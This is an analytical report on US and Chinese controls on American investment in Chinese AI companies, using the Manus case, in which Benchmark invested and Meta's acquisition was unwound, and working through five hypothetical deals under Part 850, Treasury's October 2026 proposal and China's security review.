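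These figures are hard to reconcile with Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026), which describes Benchmark as Manus's largest shareholder before the Meta deal. Founders of a three-year-old startup usually own much more than 15%. Caixin may have meant the largest outside investor, or Benchmark may have bought other shares.

Two weeks after the round, two people told Semafor that Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the Outbound Investment Security Program covered the investment and, if not, why not. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) says the inquiry followed criticism of Benchmark from other technology investors. Treasury and Benchmark declined to comment.

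If the round closed on 25 April, Part 850's 30-day filing period ran until 25 May. Semafor published its story on 9 May, before that deadline, and its reporter took Benchmark's decision not to notify Treasury at the outset as a sign that something was wrong with the process.

Several American law firms had advised Benchmark that it didn't need to file. They argued that Manus was not developing its own AI models and was not really based in China. Either reason, if correct, would have been enough.

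### Agents built on other companies' models

The lawyers called Manus a "wrapper", a company that builds products on existing AI models. Its agent ran on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and Manus only fine-tuned some of them.

The lawyers were probably right that Benchmark didn't have to file, though the argument that Manus develops no AI system is wrong. The agent counts as an AI system under Part 850's broad definition, and Butterfly Effect developed it. The better argument is that the agent met none of the criteria that make an investment notifiable or prohibited. A general-purpose agent for research and report writing has no listed use, unless the company also intended it for something like cybersecurity. The remaining criteria concern training compute, and the agent doesn't meet them because writing instructions and ordinary code around someone else's model requires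 no training.

Fine-tuning weakens the argument. It means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Part 850's exemption for internal fine-tuning would not have covered Manus, because the company was building a product for customers.

Suppose Manus took a model with 70 billion parameters, which another developer had trained on 10 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned it on 1 billion more. The two stages would take very different amounts of computation:

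- original training: 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (10 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations;
- fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

Manus's own computation would come to less than 1% of the notice threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>, while the original training would be about forty times the threshold. Benchmark would therefore have had to file only if the fine-tuning was substantial enough to count as developing the model and the total included the original developer's computation. With a very large starting model, the total could even have been above the prohibition threshold.

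The threshold also measures only training compute, so it may miss advances in agents that come from other methods. Semafor points out that recent progress has come less from training and more from running models repeatedly until they reach a good answer. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written that its agent showed "emergent capabilities".

Treasury's October 2026 proposal would close this gap by dropping the compute thresholds and, on Rhodium Group's reading, covering agent software. Benchmark's lawyers could still argue that Manus did not develop the models from Anthropic and Alibaba, but they would also have to show that it did not develop its own agent, which would be much harder. If the proposed rules had been in force in 2025, they would have prohibited the investment, provided Manus had the specified ties to China.

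### Whether Manus was Chinese

The lawyers' second reason was weaker. According to Semafor, they cited Butterfly Effect's incorporation in the Cayman Islands and its employees in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China. A person familiar with the matter added that Manus kept all its data outside China, on cloud servers run by Western companies.

A company can count as Chinese under Part 850 even if it is registered in the Cayman Islands and uses foreign servers. Manus still had its Beijing and Wuhan offices when Benchmark invested. If all the investors in that round together bought no more than 15% of the shares, the founders and earlier investors held at least 85%. The founders and the known earlier backers were mostly Chinese, so Manus would then probably have met the 50% ownership test wherever its headquarters were.

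Treasury has not announced the result of its inquiry. Its 2026 fine on Amidi was the programme's first penalty, so it had not fined Benchmark before then. Part 850 looks at what the investor knew at the time of the deal, and Manus moved to Singapore in June, after Benchmark invested, though Rhodium Group thinks the move made the review hard to justify. Alternatively, Treasury may have accepted the wrapper argument or decided that a contested case was a poor first test of new rules.

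Other funds considering an investment in an AI agent startup can't tell which of these explanations is right, so the inquiry gives them little guidance. The COINS Act's non-binding feedback process might help in such cases, particularly if Treasury publishes anonymised answers.

### The move to Singapore and the sale to Meta

Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in June 2025, according to Trivium China. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company laid off staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence. Zhou says Manus also shifted its business towards overseas markets.

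Meta took over Manus on 29 December 2025, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Meta did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at more than $2 billion, at least four times the $500 million valuation from earlier in the year. Zhou says the deal also involved bringing Manus's main technical staff and its technology into Meta.

Meta promised that no Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI would remain, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). This would have helped Meta qualify for Part 850's exception for complete buyouts of Chinese owners. In Beijing, the promise was more likely to cause alarm, because it meant an American competitor would wholly own a well-known company founded by Chinese engineers.

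### The review and the prohibition

In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale complied with the laws on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. In March, the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Ji Yichao and chief executive Xiao Hong, from leaving China during the review. The restriction is known from press reports rather than a published order.

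On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) issued a one-sentence notice from the security review office prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and telling the parties to undo it. The office gave no reasons. Zhou believes this was the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 security review measures.

The office based its decision on foreign investment law, although the commerce ministry had named other laws in January. One possible reason is that the technology export catalogue did not clearly cover Manus's product. The ministries did not propose adding agents until October 2026, six months after the prohibition. The investment measures, by contrast, let the office act against any foreign takeover in a broadly defined set of important sectors. Meta had bought the whole company, so it had clearly gained control.

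### China's claim over a Singapore company

The office did not explain why measures on investment within China covered the purchase of a Singapore company, so outsiders can only infer its reasoning from the measures and the facts of the case.

The simplest basis would be something Manus still owned in China. The measures cover indirect investment, so if Butterfly Effect still had a Chinese subsidiary, Meta acquired it along with the parent. It isn't clear how much was left. Zhou writes in one passage that Manus reduced its workforce in China and in another that the founders shut down its Chinese operations. Even a subsidiary with no staff might be enough if it still existed as a legal entity.

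The office could also have relied on where the technology came from. According to Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, Manus had developed much of its technology in China, including its algorithms and its method of coordinating several models. Zhou argues that substance matters more than registration, so this work, the founders and the data tied Manus to China even after its headquarters had moved. The office has not confirmed this reading of its decision.

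That reading explains the outcome but is harder to square with the measures' text. They cover purchases of domestic enterprises' shares or assets, and a Singapore company is not obviously a domestic enterprise just because its engineers used to work in Wuhan. If officials relied instead on Trivium China's suggestion that the technology should never have left China, they would have to show that moving it to Singapore in 2025 broke a rule. Zhou says only that export approval was necessary "to the extent" that the technology fell into a controlled category.

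Zhou says Manus reportedly depended on large amounts of data connected to China, which would make China's data laws apply, but Semafor's source said Manus stored everything on servers outside the country. Both could be true if the data came from users or engineers in China. In that case, though, the data had left China before Meta was involved, and Meta's purchase changed only who owned it.

Chinese courts are unlikely to test this reasoning because review decisions are final. If Meta had refused to comply and someone had tried to enforce the order in Singapore or the United States, a court there might have taken a narrower view of China's authority.

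Meta complied, although Trivium China had questioned how the office could enforce its order when neither company was in China. The founders were reportedly unable to leave China, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund depend on good relations with Chinese officials. Meta also earns advertising revenue from Chinese companies that sell abroad. Any of these factors could have mattered more than the measures' penalties.

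### How Meta gave Manus back

By 11 June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase out the product, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). The founders were then seeking $1 billion for a buyback. A week later, Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* relayed a report by The Information that HSG, ZhenFund, Tencent and other early Chinese backers would pay $2 billion, the price Meta had paid. The founders may have meant their $1 billion to cover only part of that sum, or they may have hoped for a discount.

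On 11 August, Manus told its users that it would soon be independent again. It said it would delete some users' data dating from 29 December onwards, when Meta owned the company. The affected users had until 23 August to make backups, and Manus later offered a portal for restoring them. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming a country. The requirements could have come from the Chinese order, but privacy laws elsewhere might also have prevented Meta from handing over data it had collected as owner.

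The buyback almost certainly closed. On 12 August, Caixin cited a person close to Manus as saying that the former investors had bought the company back for $2 billion. China Money Network reported that by 1 September Manus was operating independently again under Xiao, Ji and their co-founder Zhang Tao. On 8 October, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million from new and existing investors. New investors would hardly have put in that much if Meta still owned the shares. The buyback's terms are less certain, because the price and the list of buyers come from unnamed people.

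An order like this can require the companies to return the shares and separate the data, but it can't undo what Meta's engineers learned from months of access to Manus's technology. China's review office could have prevented that only by stopping the deal before it closed, and it isn't known whether Meta or Manus ever filed for a review.

### What happened to the American shareholders' money

Caixin's source said that Benchmark took no part in the buyback and that Tencent acquired its former stake, which made Tencent the largest shareholder.

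| Party | When Meta bought Manus | When Meta gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Sold its stake to Meta | Did not return; Tencent took over the stake |
| Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund | Sold their stakes to Meta | Bought the company back with other former investors |
| The founders | Joined Meta with the company | Returned to running it independently |
| Meta | Paid a reported $2 billion or more | Received a reported $2 billion |

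Benchmark therefore seems to have kept what Meta paid it. If it had returned the money, it would normally have got its shares back, and Tencent could not have acquired them from Meta. Neither Benchmark nor Meta has published the amount. The combined stake of everyone who invested in the $75 million round, including the Chinese firms, would have been worth roughly $260 million to $300 million, assuming a stake of 13% to 15% and a price of $2 billion. This estimate ignores any special rights attached to their shares. Benchmark's own proceeds could also have been lower if Meta had held back part of the price for later payment, as buyers often do.

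The reversal roughly cancelled the sale for the Chinese investors, who received money from Meta in the winter and paid it back at the same company valuation in the summer. Tencent ended up with more of Manus than before because it also had to pay for Benchmark's share. Meta recovered roughly the purchase price but lost the product, the team, and the money it had spent integrating and then separating the business.

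The result was not quite the situation that existed before Meta's purchase, which is what the measures say the parties to a prohibited deal must restore. In that situation, Benchmark was a leading shareholder. There are several possible reasons why it didn't come back:

- It had made about four times its money in eight months and may have been happy to stop there.
- Buying the shares back would have been a new transaction under Part 850, so Benchmark would have had to defend its "wrapper" argument again, with Treasury already watching.
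- The buyback came after the reported April 2026 guidance on American money.

Nobody involved has explained Benchmark's absence, so it is weak evidence that the Chinese government keeps American investors out. The October funding round is also weak evidence. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led it, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the title gives the amount in Singapore dollars). None of the named investors is an American venture firm, but their funds may include money from American limited partners.

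Chinese officials intervened when an American company bought all of Manus, but there is no public sign that they objected to Benchmark's original investment. Under the written rules, a stake of 15% or less would not normally have needed a filing.

### What the decision settles and leaves open

The Manus decision shows that the review office is willing to undo a completed acquisition of an AI company, and that moving the headquarters and dismissing staff does not reliably protect a deal. An order can also succeed against a large American buyer, as Meta gave up the company about four months after the notice, even though Trivium China had thought it unclear how Beijing could force it to.

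The Manus decision is less useful as a precedent. Administrative decisions in China do not bind later reviewers the way a US appeals court's ruling binds lower courts, and a decision without reasons gives lawyers no principle to apply. Zhou sees a similar attitude in two older cases, Coca-Cola's attempt to buy the juice maker Huiyuan and the Carlyle Group's attempt to buy into the machinery maker Xugong. Both came before the current measures and involved large businesses that were plainly in China, so they offer little guidance on a startup that has left the country.

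Because the notice gives no reasons, outsiders don't know how much the buyer's nationality mattered. If officials mainly wanted to keep Manus's technology from an American competitor, they might have approved a Japanese or Emirati buyer. If they were more concerned about companies avoiding Chinese rules by moving abroad, they might have blocked any foreign purchase.

It is also unclear whether Meta could have saved the deal by offering concessions, such as keeping some research in China or leaving certain technology out of the sale. The office may have rejected such an offer, or the parties may never have made one.

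For founders who have already left China, the hardest question is how long their company remains under the office's jurisdiction. Manus had been in Singapore for only about six months when Meta bought it, and its main product predated the move. A startup has a much stronger case that it is no longer Chinese if it left five years ago and has since rebuilt its software with engineers hired abroad.

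## How the two sets of controls compare, and how a deal passes through both

In the Manus case, Treasury questioned an American fund's minority stake, while the NDRC undid an American company's purchase of the whole business. The two governments' controls overlap but are not identical, so a deal can comply with one set and still fail under the other.

### The controls side by side

The two Chinese controls that most directly affect US investment in AI companies are the published security review and the unpublished April 2026 guidance. The table's description of the guidance comes from Bloomberg's report, which the NDRC denied.

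| | Part 850 | April 2026 guidance, as reported | China's security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The American investor | The Chinese company | The foreign investor or the Chinese party |
| What triggers it | The purpose of the company's AI systems, or their training compute | American capital, at companies officials have chosen | Foreign control of a company in an important sector, or any stake in a defence-related one |
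| Text | Published | Unpublished | Published |
| Default outcome | Allowed, allowed with notice, or prohibited, depending on the company's work | Refused unless the government approves | Allowed unless the office objects, but the parties must wait for its decision |
| Indirect money | Covers foreign funds that Americans control, and some American commitments to other foreign funds | Unknown | Covers indirect investment, including through offshore parents |
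| Exceptions | Listed shares, small commitments to foreign funds, full buyouts and several others | None known | No general exemption, even for listed shares |
| Penalties | Fines, forced sale, and prison for wilful violations | None reported | Forced sale and a negative credit record |
| Appeal | Federal courts | None known | None |

Treasury's October 2026 proposal would change two of these entries for AI. Developing any AI system would trigger the American rules, and the outcome would be a prohibition unless an exception applied.

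The right of appeal matters most when a rule is unclear. In 2019, a federal court in Texas threw out a $2 million sanctions fine against ExxonMobil because Treasury had not given the company fair notice that its conduct was illegal. A Chinese founder punished for ignoring the April guidance would have an even stronger fair-notice complaint, since nobody has published the guidance. But officials could instead delay the company's stock market listing, leaving the founder with no decision to challenge. The COINS Act also lets Chinese companies petition for removal from Treasury's planned list, according to Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act.

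Under both Part 850 and the guidance, the party responsible for complying needs information that the other side holds. An American fund has to find out how much compute the company used to train its models. A Chinese company has to find out where the fund got its money, but funds usually keep their lists of limited partners confidential.

### Whether China's controls mirror the American ones

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said the order to undo the Manus sale "mirrors U.S. export controls, entity lists, and investment curbs on China", according to Michigan Public's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The comparison with investment curbs is loose. The order stopped a foreigner from buying a company that China regards as its own, which is CFIUS's job in the United States. CFIUS has also forced foreign owners to sell after a purchase, including the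 Chinese games company Kunlun, which sold the dating app Grindr in 2020. China's security review measures also took effect four years before Part 850, so they can't be a response to it.

Part 850's closest counterpart in Chinese law is the outbound investment regulation of July 2026, since both restrict what a country's own investors do abroad. But Caixin Global's *The geopolitics of capital and China's outbound investment overhaul* (2026) argues that China, the United States, the European Union and Japan are responding to the same geopolitical divisions rather than imitating one another.

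China also required approval or notification for many overseas investments before the United States had any comparable programme. When Treasury was drafting Part 850, the US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2024), which represents American companies, told it that the United States "should not replicate China's system".

The April 2026 guidance is China's closest counterpart to Part 850. Both cover American investment in Chinese AI companies. Part 850 applies only to companies with ties to China, and the guidance reportedly applies only to American capital, so neither covers a French fund with no American involvement. Both can apply even when the investor doesn't gain control, and both allow Americans to sell shares they already own.

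Part 850 classifies companies by what they do, so two developers with the same models, customers and plans are treated the same. Under China's guidance, officials decide which companies to instruct and which investments to approve, so they could treat those two developers differently.

Chinese officials can also approve deals. The US programme has no equivalent, apart from an exemption for deals in the US national interest, which is rarely suitable. The US Treasury says many investors and lawyers have contacted it in addition to those who filed notifications, but such contact does not amount to clearance.

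The October 2026 proposal would extend the American rules to every Chinese AI developer, including all the leading companies that reportedly received the guidance, so the two sets of controls would be more alike in breadth. Their methods would differ more, because Washington would treat nearly every private deal the same way while Beijing would still decide case by case.

The mirror claim is therefore right that both governments restrict American funding of leading Chinese AI developers, but it is not a reliable way to predict how either government will treat a particular deal.

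### Five deals

The next table applies the rules to five deals. "Certain" means that the published or proposed text settles the point on the facts given. "Likely" means that the answer is the best reading of an incomplete text or of press reports. "Unknown" means that the answer depends on a decision or instruction that nobody can predict from public information. The middle column assumes that Treasury adopts its proposal as drafted.

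| Deal | Part 850 | October 2026 proposal | Chinese controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American fund leads a round in a Beijing model developer | Allowed with notice (certain) | Prohibited (certain) | Needs clearance (likely); whether it gets it (unknown) |
| An American endowment is a limited partner in an Asian fund that leads the round | Exempt with a contractual assurance (certain) | Exempt with an assurance, possibly a much broader one (likely) | The fund must file (likely); whether the endowment's money counts as American (unknown) |
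| An American fund buys existing ByteDance shares | At least notifiable (likely); whether prohibited (unknown) | Prohibited (likely) | ByteDance needs clearance (likely); whether it gets it (unknown) |
| An American company buys a Singapore startup with Chinese founders | Exempt as a full buyout (likely) | Exempt if the buyout exception remains (likely) | Officials can review it (likely); the result (unknown) |
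| An American fund buys shares on the Hong Kong exchange | Exempt (certain) | Exempt (likely) | Nothing to file (likely) |

### Leading a round in Beijing

Suppose a California fund buys 20% of a Beijing developer, takes a board seat and can veto the annual budget. The developer's largest model took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, about as many as Kimi K2. The developer has no military, intelligence or surveillance products and is not on any American blacklist.

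Part 850 allows the fund to invest if it notifies Treasury within 30 days of closing, but the October proposal would bar it from investing at all.

In China, the fund's rights probably amount to "actual control", so the parties would have to file for a security review before closing. They would not have to file if the fund took only 2% and no special rights. The deal would still require a notice to Treasury, and it would still need officials' approval if they have given the developer the April guidance. No company has publicly reported receiving such an approval or being refused one.

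The Chinese review can take about five months, long enough for a deal's status under the US rules to change. A developer raising money to train larger models may well finish one in that time, and if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a deal that was notifiable at signing becomes prohibited before it closes. The fund therefore needs to repeat the Part 850 test just before closing, and should have a contractual right to withdraw.

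The US rules may also change while China reviews the deal. A full review that began in early December 2026 would last until about May 2027, roughly two months after Treasury's deadline for issuing its final rules. Unless those rules protect deals already signed but not closed, the fund could get Beijing's approval and find that US law no longer allowed the purchase.

### The endowment in an Asian fund

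Now suppose a Singapore fund leads the same round on the same terms. Its manager has no American owners or partners, but an American endowment has committed $20 million of the fund's $200 million.

Part 850 does not apply to the fund itself, and a binding assurance about how the endowment's money will be used exempts its commitment. The manager then pays for the Beijing shares out of the other $180 million. Without an assurance, an endowment that knew the fund would probably invest in Chinese AI would have to notify Treasury of this investment, and would violate the rule if the developer had a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

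That assurance may have to become much broader. Sidley points out that the COINS Act words it differently from Part 850 and, read literally, would require the fund to promise not to put the endowment's money into any company from a country of concern, whatever its business. The manager could not invest the $20 million even in a restaurant chain in Chengdu. Sidley is unsure whether Congress intended this or made a drafting error that Treasury could correct in its rules. If the literal reading prevails, American institutions would find it hard to join ordinary Asian funds, many of which invest in China.

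The result also changes if one of the manager's partners is an American citizen. Under Part 850, that partner may work on this deal, because it would only be notifiable if an American made it. Under the October proposal it would be prohibited, so the partner would have to stay out of it and every other investment in a Chinese AI developer. The Act relaxes the duty in one respect. On Sidley's reading, an American who works for a Gulf pension fund, for example, could direct the pension fund's limited-partner commitment to the Singapore fund without breaking the rule on directing other people's deals.

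China's security review treats the Singapore fund as a foreign investor. The fund probably has to file because it has a 20% stake and a budget veto, whether or not it has American limited partners.

The April guidance is harder to apply. If "American capital" means the money that pays for the shares, the assurance the endowment obtained for Treasury's purposes also helps with Chinese officials, because none of its $20 million goes into the developer. If officials look at the whole fund, which is 10% American, the developer might need approval. Nobody has published a percentage below which a fund's American limited partners don't count.

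### Existing ByteDance shares

Suppose an American fund agrees to buy $50 million of ByteDance shares from an early investor. Part 850 covers secondary sales, and ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing and develops large AI models, so the fund very likely must at least notify Treasury. If any of ByteDance's models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the purchase is prohibited.

The compute figure is harder to find out in a secondary sale than in a funding round. A startup that wants a fund's money has a reason to answer its questions, but ByteDance gains little by giving technical details to someone buying another investor's shares, and the seller may not know them. The October proposal would ban the purchase regardless of compute, so the buyer would no longer need the figure.

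At ByteDance's November 2026 buyback valuation of about $400 billion, $50 million buys a little over 0.01% of the company. That stake gives the fund no control, so the fund probably doesn't have to file under China's security review measures. But the reported restriction on ByteDance would stop the company from approving the sale without government clearance.

The fund might try to avoid needing ByteDance's consent by buying into an offshore vehicle that already holds the shares. The vehicle would remain the registered shareholder, so ByteDance might have no right to object. Bloomberg's report does not mention such sales. However, Part 850 covers indirect as well as direct purchases of shares, so the US restrictions might still apply.

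### A Singapore startup with Chinese founders

An American software company wants to buy all of a startup in Singapore. The founders are Chinese citizens who own 60% of it. They moved the company from Beijing two years ago and still spend part of the year there. The startup makes an AI agent and has trained a model using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the notice threshold.

The founders' 60% stake makes the startup a covered foreign person, and its AI model would normally make the deal notifiable. But Part 850 exempts the purchase if the startup stops being a covered foreign person once the deal closes. That could happen here because the buyer is purchasing every share held by Chinese owners and the business is outside China. The buyer would have to check that engineers in Beijing don't still do most of the startup's work.

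Even if the final rules keep the buyout exception, the October proposal could complicate this because, on Rhodium Group's reading, it would also cover companies that a Chinese citizen can direct. Buyers of startups usually want the founders to stay, and if a founder keeps running the Singapore business as an employee, someone could argue that a Chinese citizen still directs it. The better answer is that the American parent directs it, since it can dismiss the founder. Otherwise, employing a Chinese manager could bring an American company's own subsidiary under the ban. A cautious buyer would still want Treasury to confirm that interpretation.

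Chinese law is the greater risk. The security review office undid Meta's purchase of Manus, which had also moved to Singapore, and officials have since gained another way to intervene. According to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, the security review in the July 2026 outbound regulation covers transfers and disposals of overseas assets as well as new investments. That could include the founders' sale of their Singapore shares, but only if officials treat the founders as Chinese investors. The time the founders spend in Beijing might be enough for that.

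Conventus Law calls the regulation China's "clearest legal basis yet" for reviewing and unwinding overseas deals by Chinese investors. Mayer Brown warns companies that buying or possessing assets unlawfully transferred out of China carries risk under Chinese law. So if the founders took controlled technology to Singapore without a licence, the American buyer could itself face legal risk. In Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*, lawyers at Freshfields say that deals involving people with Chinese ties will need deeper checks and earlier planning.

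The April guidance probably adds nothing here, since Bloomberg described it as covering funding rounds and ByteDance's secondary sales. It is unknown whether officials would review this startup or what they would decide. The startup's two years in Singapore put it in a somewhat better position than Manus.

### Shares listed in Hong Kong

If an American fund buys 1% of MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange, Part 850 exempts the purchase no matter how large MiniMax's models are, as long as the fund gets no rights beyond standard minority protections.

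Treasury has made this exemption easier to use. It previously held that the right to nominate a board candidate went beyond standard protections. This was a problem for investors in companies incorporated in Hong Kong, where a shareholder with 2.5% generally has that right. Treasury changed its position in December 2025, according to McDermott's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act*. A right to nominate is now acceptable if similar shareholders have it too, but a right to appoint a director still takes the purchase outside the exemption.

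The same guidance confirms that Americans can buy some newly issued shares. Before a company lists, a fund may agree to buy its shares, as long as they are publicly traded by the time the fund acquires them. After the listing, the fund may buy more new shares if they are of the same class as those already trading. In both cases, the fund's money goes to the company.

As a result, an American fund could legally buy $100 million of new shares from MiniMax, which could spend the money on training its next model. But the same fund would have to notify Treasury if it bought $25,000 of shares in an unlisted startup that makes software for robots.

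The October proposal would keep this exemption. The COINS Act does not limit its exemption to shares with standard minority rights, but Sidley thinks Treasury may keep that limit in its rules.

In China, a 1% shareholder has no control and probably does not have to file anything. The April guidance would also be difficult to apply to trading on an exchange, because it relies on the company to refuse the investor. MiniMax does not choose who buys its shares on the exchange and usually will not know in advance. But it helps decide, with its banks, who receives new shares in a private placement. Officials could ask a listed company to exclude Americans from one, though there are no reports that they have.

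### Why a deal needs both governments

Each government can stop a deal, but neither can make it happen on its own:

| | China allows the deal | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **American law allows it** | The deal can go ahead | China's refusal stops it |
| **American law prohibits it** | The American ban stops it | Either would have stopped it |

A deal must pass both sets of controls, so China's condition or an American ban changes the outcome only if the other country would have allowed the deal.

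Suppose American funds want to make 100 investments in Chinese AI developers. Part 850 prohibits 30 of them, and Chinese officials refuse 40% of the remaining 70, so they stop 28 deals and 42 go ahead. If new American rules prohibited 95 of the 100, Chinese officials would stop only two deals. They would be just as strict as before, but would have only five deals to review.

These numbers are invented, but the real overlap may already be large. The companies that reportedly received the April guidance are among China's leading developers, which are the most likely to train models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is already close to that threshold on a rough estimate. If K3 is above it, American funds can't buy new Moonshot shares today, even if the NDRC approves the deal. The guidance matters more for a developer whose largest model is well below the threshold, if officials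 have given that developer the same instruction.

An American fund can usually comply with both governments by not investing. Even when both governments allow a deal, the fund may be unable to file a complete notice with Treasury. The notice requires details about the Beijing developer's customers, which the developer may be unwilling to provide or Chinese law may restrict it from sending abroad. Mayer Brown notes that the outbound regulation restates Chinese companies' duty to follow Chinese law when they hand over evidence in foreign investigations.

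### What an American ban would leave

If Treasury adopts the October proposal, American funds could no longer buy new or existing shares in private Chinese AI developers, except perhaps in deals of $50,000 or less. The deals that would remain include:

- purchases of listed shares, including some new ones;
- commitments to foreign funds that keep the American investor's money out of covered deals;
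- full buyouts of companies that have left China, if the final rules keep that exception;
- investments in Chinese companies that use AI but do not develop it or do other listed work;
- ordinary bank loans without rights that resemble ownership.

The April guidance, as reported, has little bearing on most of these cases. Buying shares on an exchange does not require the company's permission. A bank loan is not a funding round, and guidance aimed at leading AI firms is unlikely to apply to a shop that uses another company's chatbot. The guidance could still affect foreign funds with American limited partners and listed companies' sales of new shares to chosen investors.

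Chinese controls would matter most for full buyouts. To qualify for the American exception, the buyer has to remove every Chinese owner, and the business has to be outside China. Meta promised to remove the Chinese owners when it bought Manus, and China made it give the company back. Separating a startup more completely from China makes the deal safer under American law, but it also gives Chinese officials a stronger reason to stop the deal while they can.

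The Chinese guidance would still matter even if American law banned the same funding rounds. Treasury could later narrow its rules, and the COINS Act lapses in December 2032. If the American ban ended, the Chinese condition would immediately determine again whether deals could go ahead, so a future US administration could repeal its own rules and Beijing could still block the investment.

### Why Chinese approval cannot lift an American ban

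Suppose the NDRC gives a Beijing developer written permission to accept $50 million from a California fund, but the developer has a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The permission satisfies the Chinese controls, but the US restrictions still apply. Part 850 binds the fund because it is American, and the rules do not make a foreign government's approval a defence.

Only the US government can exempt the deal. The fund could ask Treasury for a national interest exemption, but it would have to show that the investment serves US interests. Chinese approval shows at most that officials in Beijing consider the deal acceptable for China.

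Treasury can also exempt deals involving countries that address similar risks through their own measures, but China's controls would not qualify. Part 850 addresses the risk that American investment will strengthen China's military, intelligence and cyber capabilities. Screening American investors for threats to China does not reduce that risk.

The approval could even make the fund's position worse. If the NDRC's letter said that the developer's models were important to national defence, the fund would have reason to suspect a military use, and Treasury could ask why it had not investigated further. If the deal would otherwise have been only notifiable, the letter's statement could be evidence that it was prohibited.

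US permission also has no legal force in China. When the NDRC prohibited the Manus deal, Meta said that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law", according to Michigan Public. Even if the deal complied with every US rule, that gave Meta no right to keep the company.

A fund planning a deal should therefore apply the American test first. It can do so without asking either government, and if American law prohibits the deal, there is no reason to spend months seeking approval in Beijing. If American law allows the deal, the developer can approach the Chinese authorities, and the fund can check the American rules again just before it pays.

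## The reasons each government gives, and the objections

Both governments say they are protecting national security. American officials worry about what US investors give Chinese AI companies, while Chinese officials worry about what those investors may take from them.

### The American argument

The fullest official statement of the American case is still President Biden's 2023 executive order, the White House's *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). The argument runs as follows:

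1. American investors bring more than money. The order lists "intangible benefits" such as prestige, help with management, contacts with investors and skilled staff, access to markets, and easier access to further financing.
2. These benefits help companies succeed, and to do so sooner.
3. A successful Chinese AI company can strengthen the Chinese military, because China has removed barriers between its civilian and defence industries. The order mentions better weapons and code-breaking.
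4. Other American controls leave this help alone. Export controls cover things like chips, software and technical data. They generally don't cover a venture capitalist's advice on whom to hire or an introduction to a customer.

President Trump kept this reasoning. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House said that China compels civilian companies to support its military and intelligence work under its Military-Civil Fusion strategy (White House, 2025). Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

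Congress took longer to accept the fourth step. In 2018 it dropped or weakened proposals to control outbound investment, partly under pressure from business, and reformed export controls instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Some members later decided this had left gaps.

Benchmark's investment in Manus is an example of the first step. Benchmark partner Chetan Puttagunta joined the startup's board around the time it moved to Singapore, according to The New York Times' *Meta Deal Reversal Deepens Split Between China and Silicon Valley* (2026). The second step is harder to establish. Manus sold for about four times its earlier valuation within months, but it also had a popular product with more than $100 million in annualised revenue, and nobody has separated Benchmark's contribution from other factors.

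The October 2026 proposal relies more heavily on the third step than Part 850 does. Part 850 applies to AI systems that have a military or other listed use, or that are large. The proposal would ban investment even in a startup whose only model sorts holiday photographs, so the case for the ban depends almost entirely on China's ability to turn civilian technology to military use. Stan reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a broader aim of stopping adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies".

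American officials also disagree about whether money alone is a problem. The intangible-benefits argument supports the exemption for listed shares, but in his memorandum Trump objects to Chinese companies raising capital by selling exchange-traded securities to Americans. If the capital itself is the danger, a large purchase of new MiniMax shares should worry Treasury far more than Amidi's small investment in Noematrix.

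### Objections to the American controls

One objection is that China has plenty of capital. Moonshot has easily filled its funding rounds, and local governments subsidise AI companies. Lawfare reports that a development zone in Beijing issues 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million) a year in vouchers that cover 30% of a company's computing costs, up to 20 million yuan per company. Five companies claiming the maximum would use up the budget. Such schemes help startups, but Moonshot's private funding is better evidence that leading developers can do without American money.

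Supporters of the ban can concede this, because their argument is about the help investors give besides money. A company that receives a computing voucher doesn't also get a board member who has built a global software company. But Chinese venture firms can now offer much of the same help. HSG, which backed both Moonshot and Manus, was the Chinese arm of Silicon Valley's Sequoia until the two separated. Chinese funds probably have more trouble introducing companies to American customers and engineers.

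Investors from other countries can also replace Americans. The New York Times reports that some Chinese founders are turning to Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Australia, where investors have fewer promising AI startups at home. To address this, the COINS Act directs the US government to encourage other countries to adopt similar controls. Until they do, the ban may mainly change who earns the profits, unless American investors offer something that others can't. A Gulf fund can invest more than Benchmark, for example, but may have fewer contacts in Silicon Valley.

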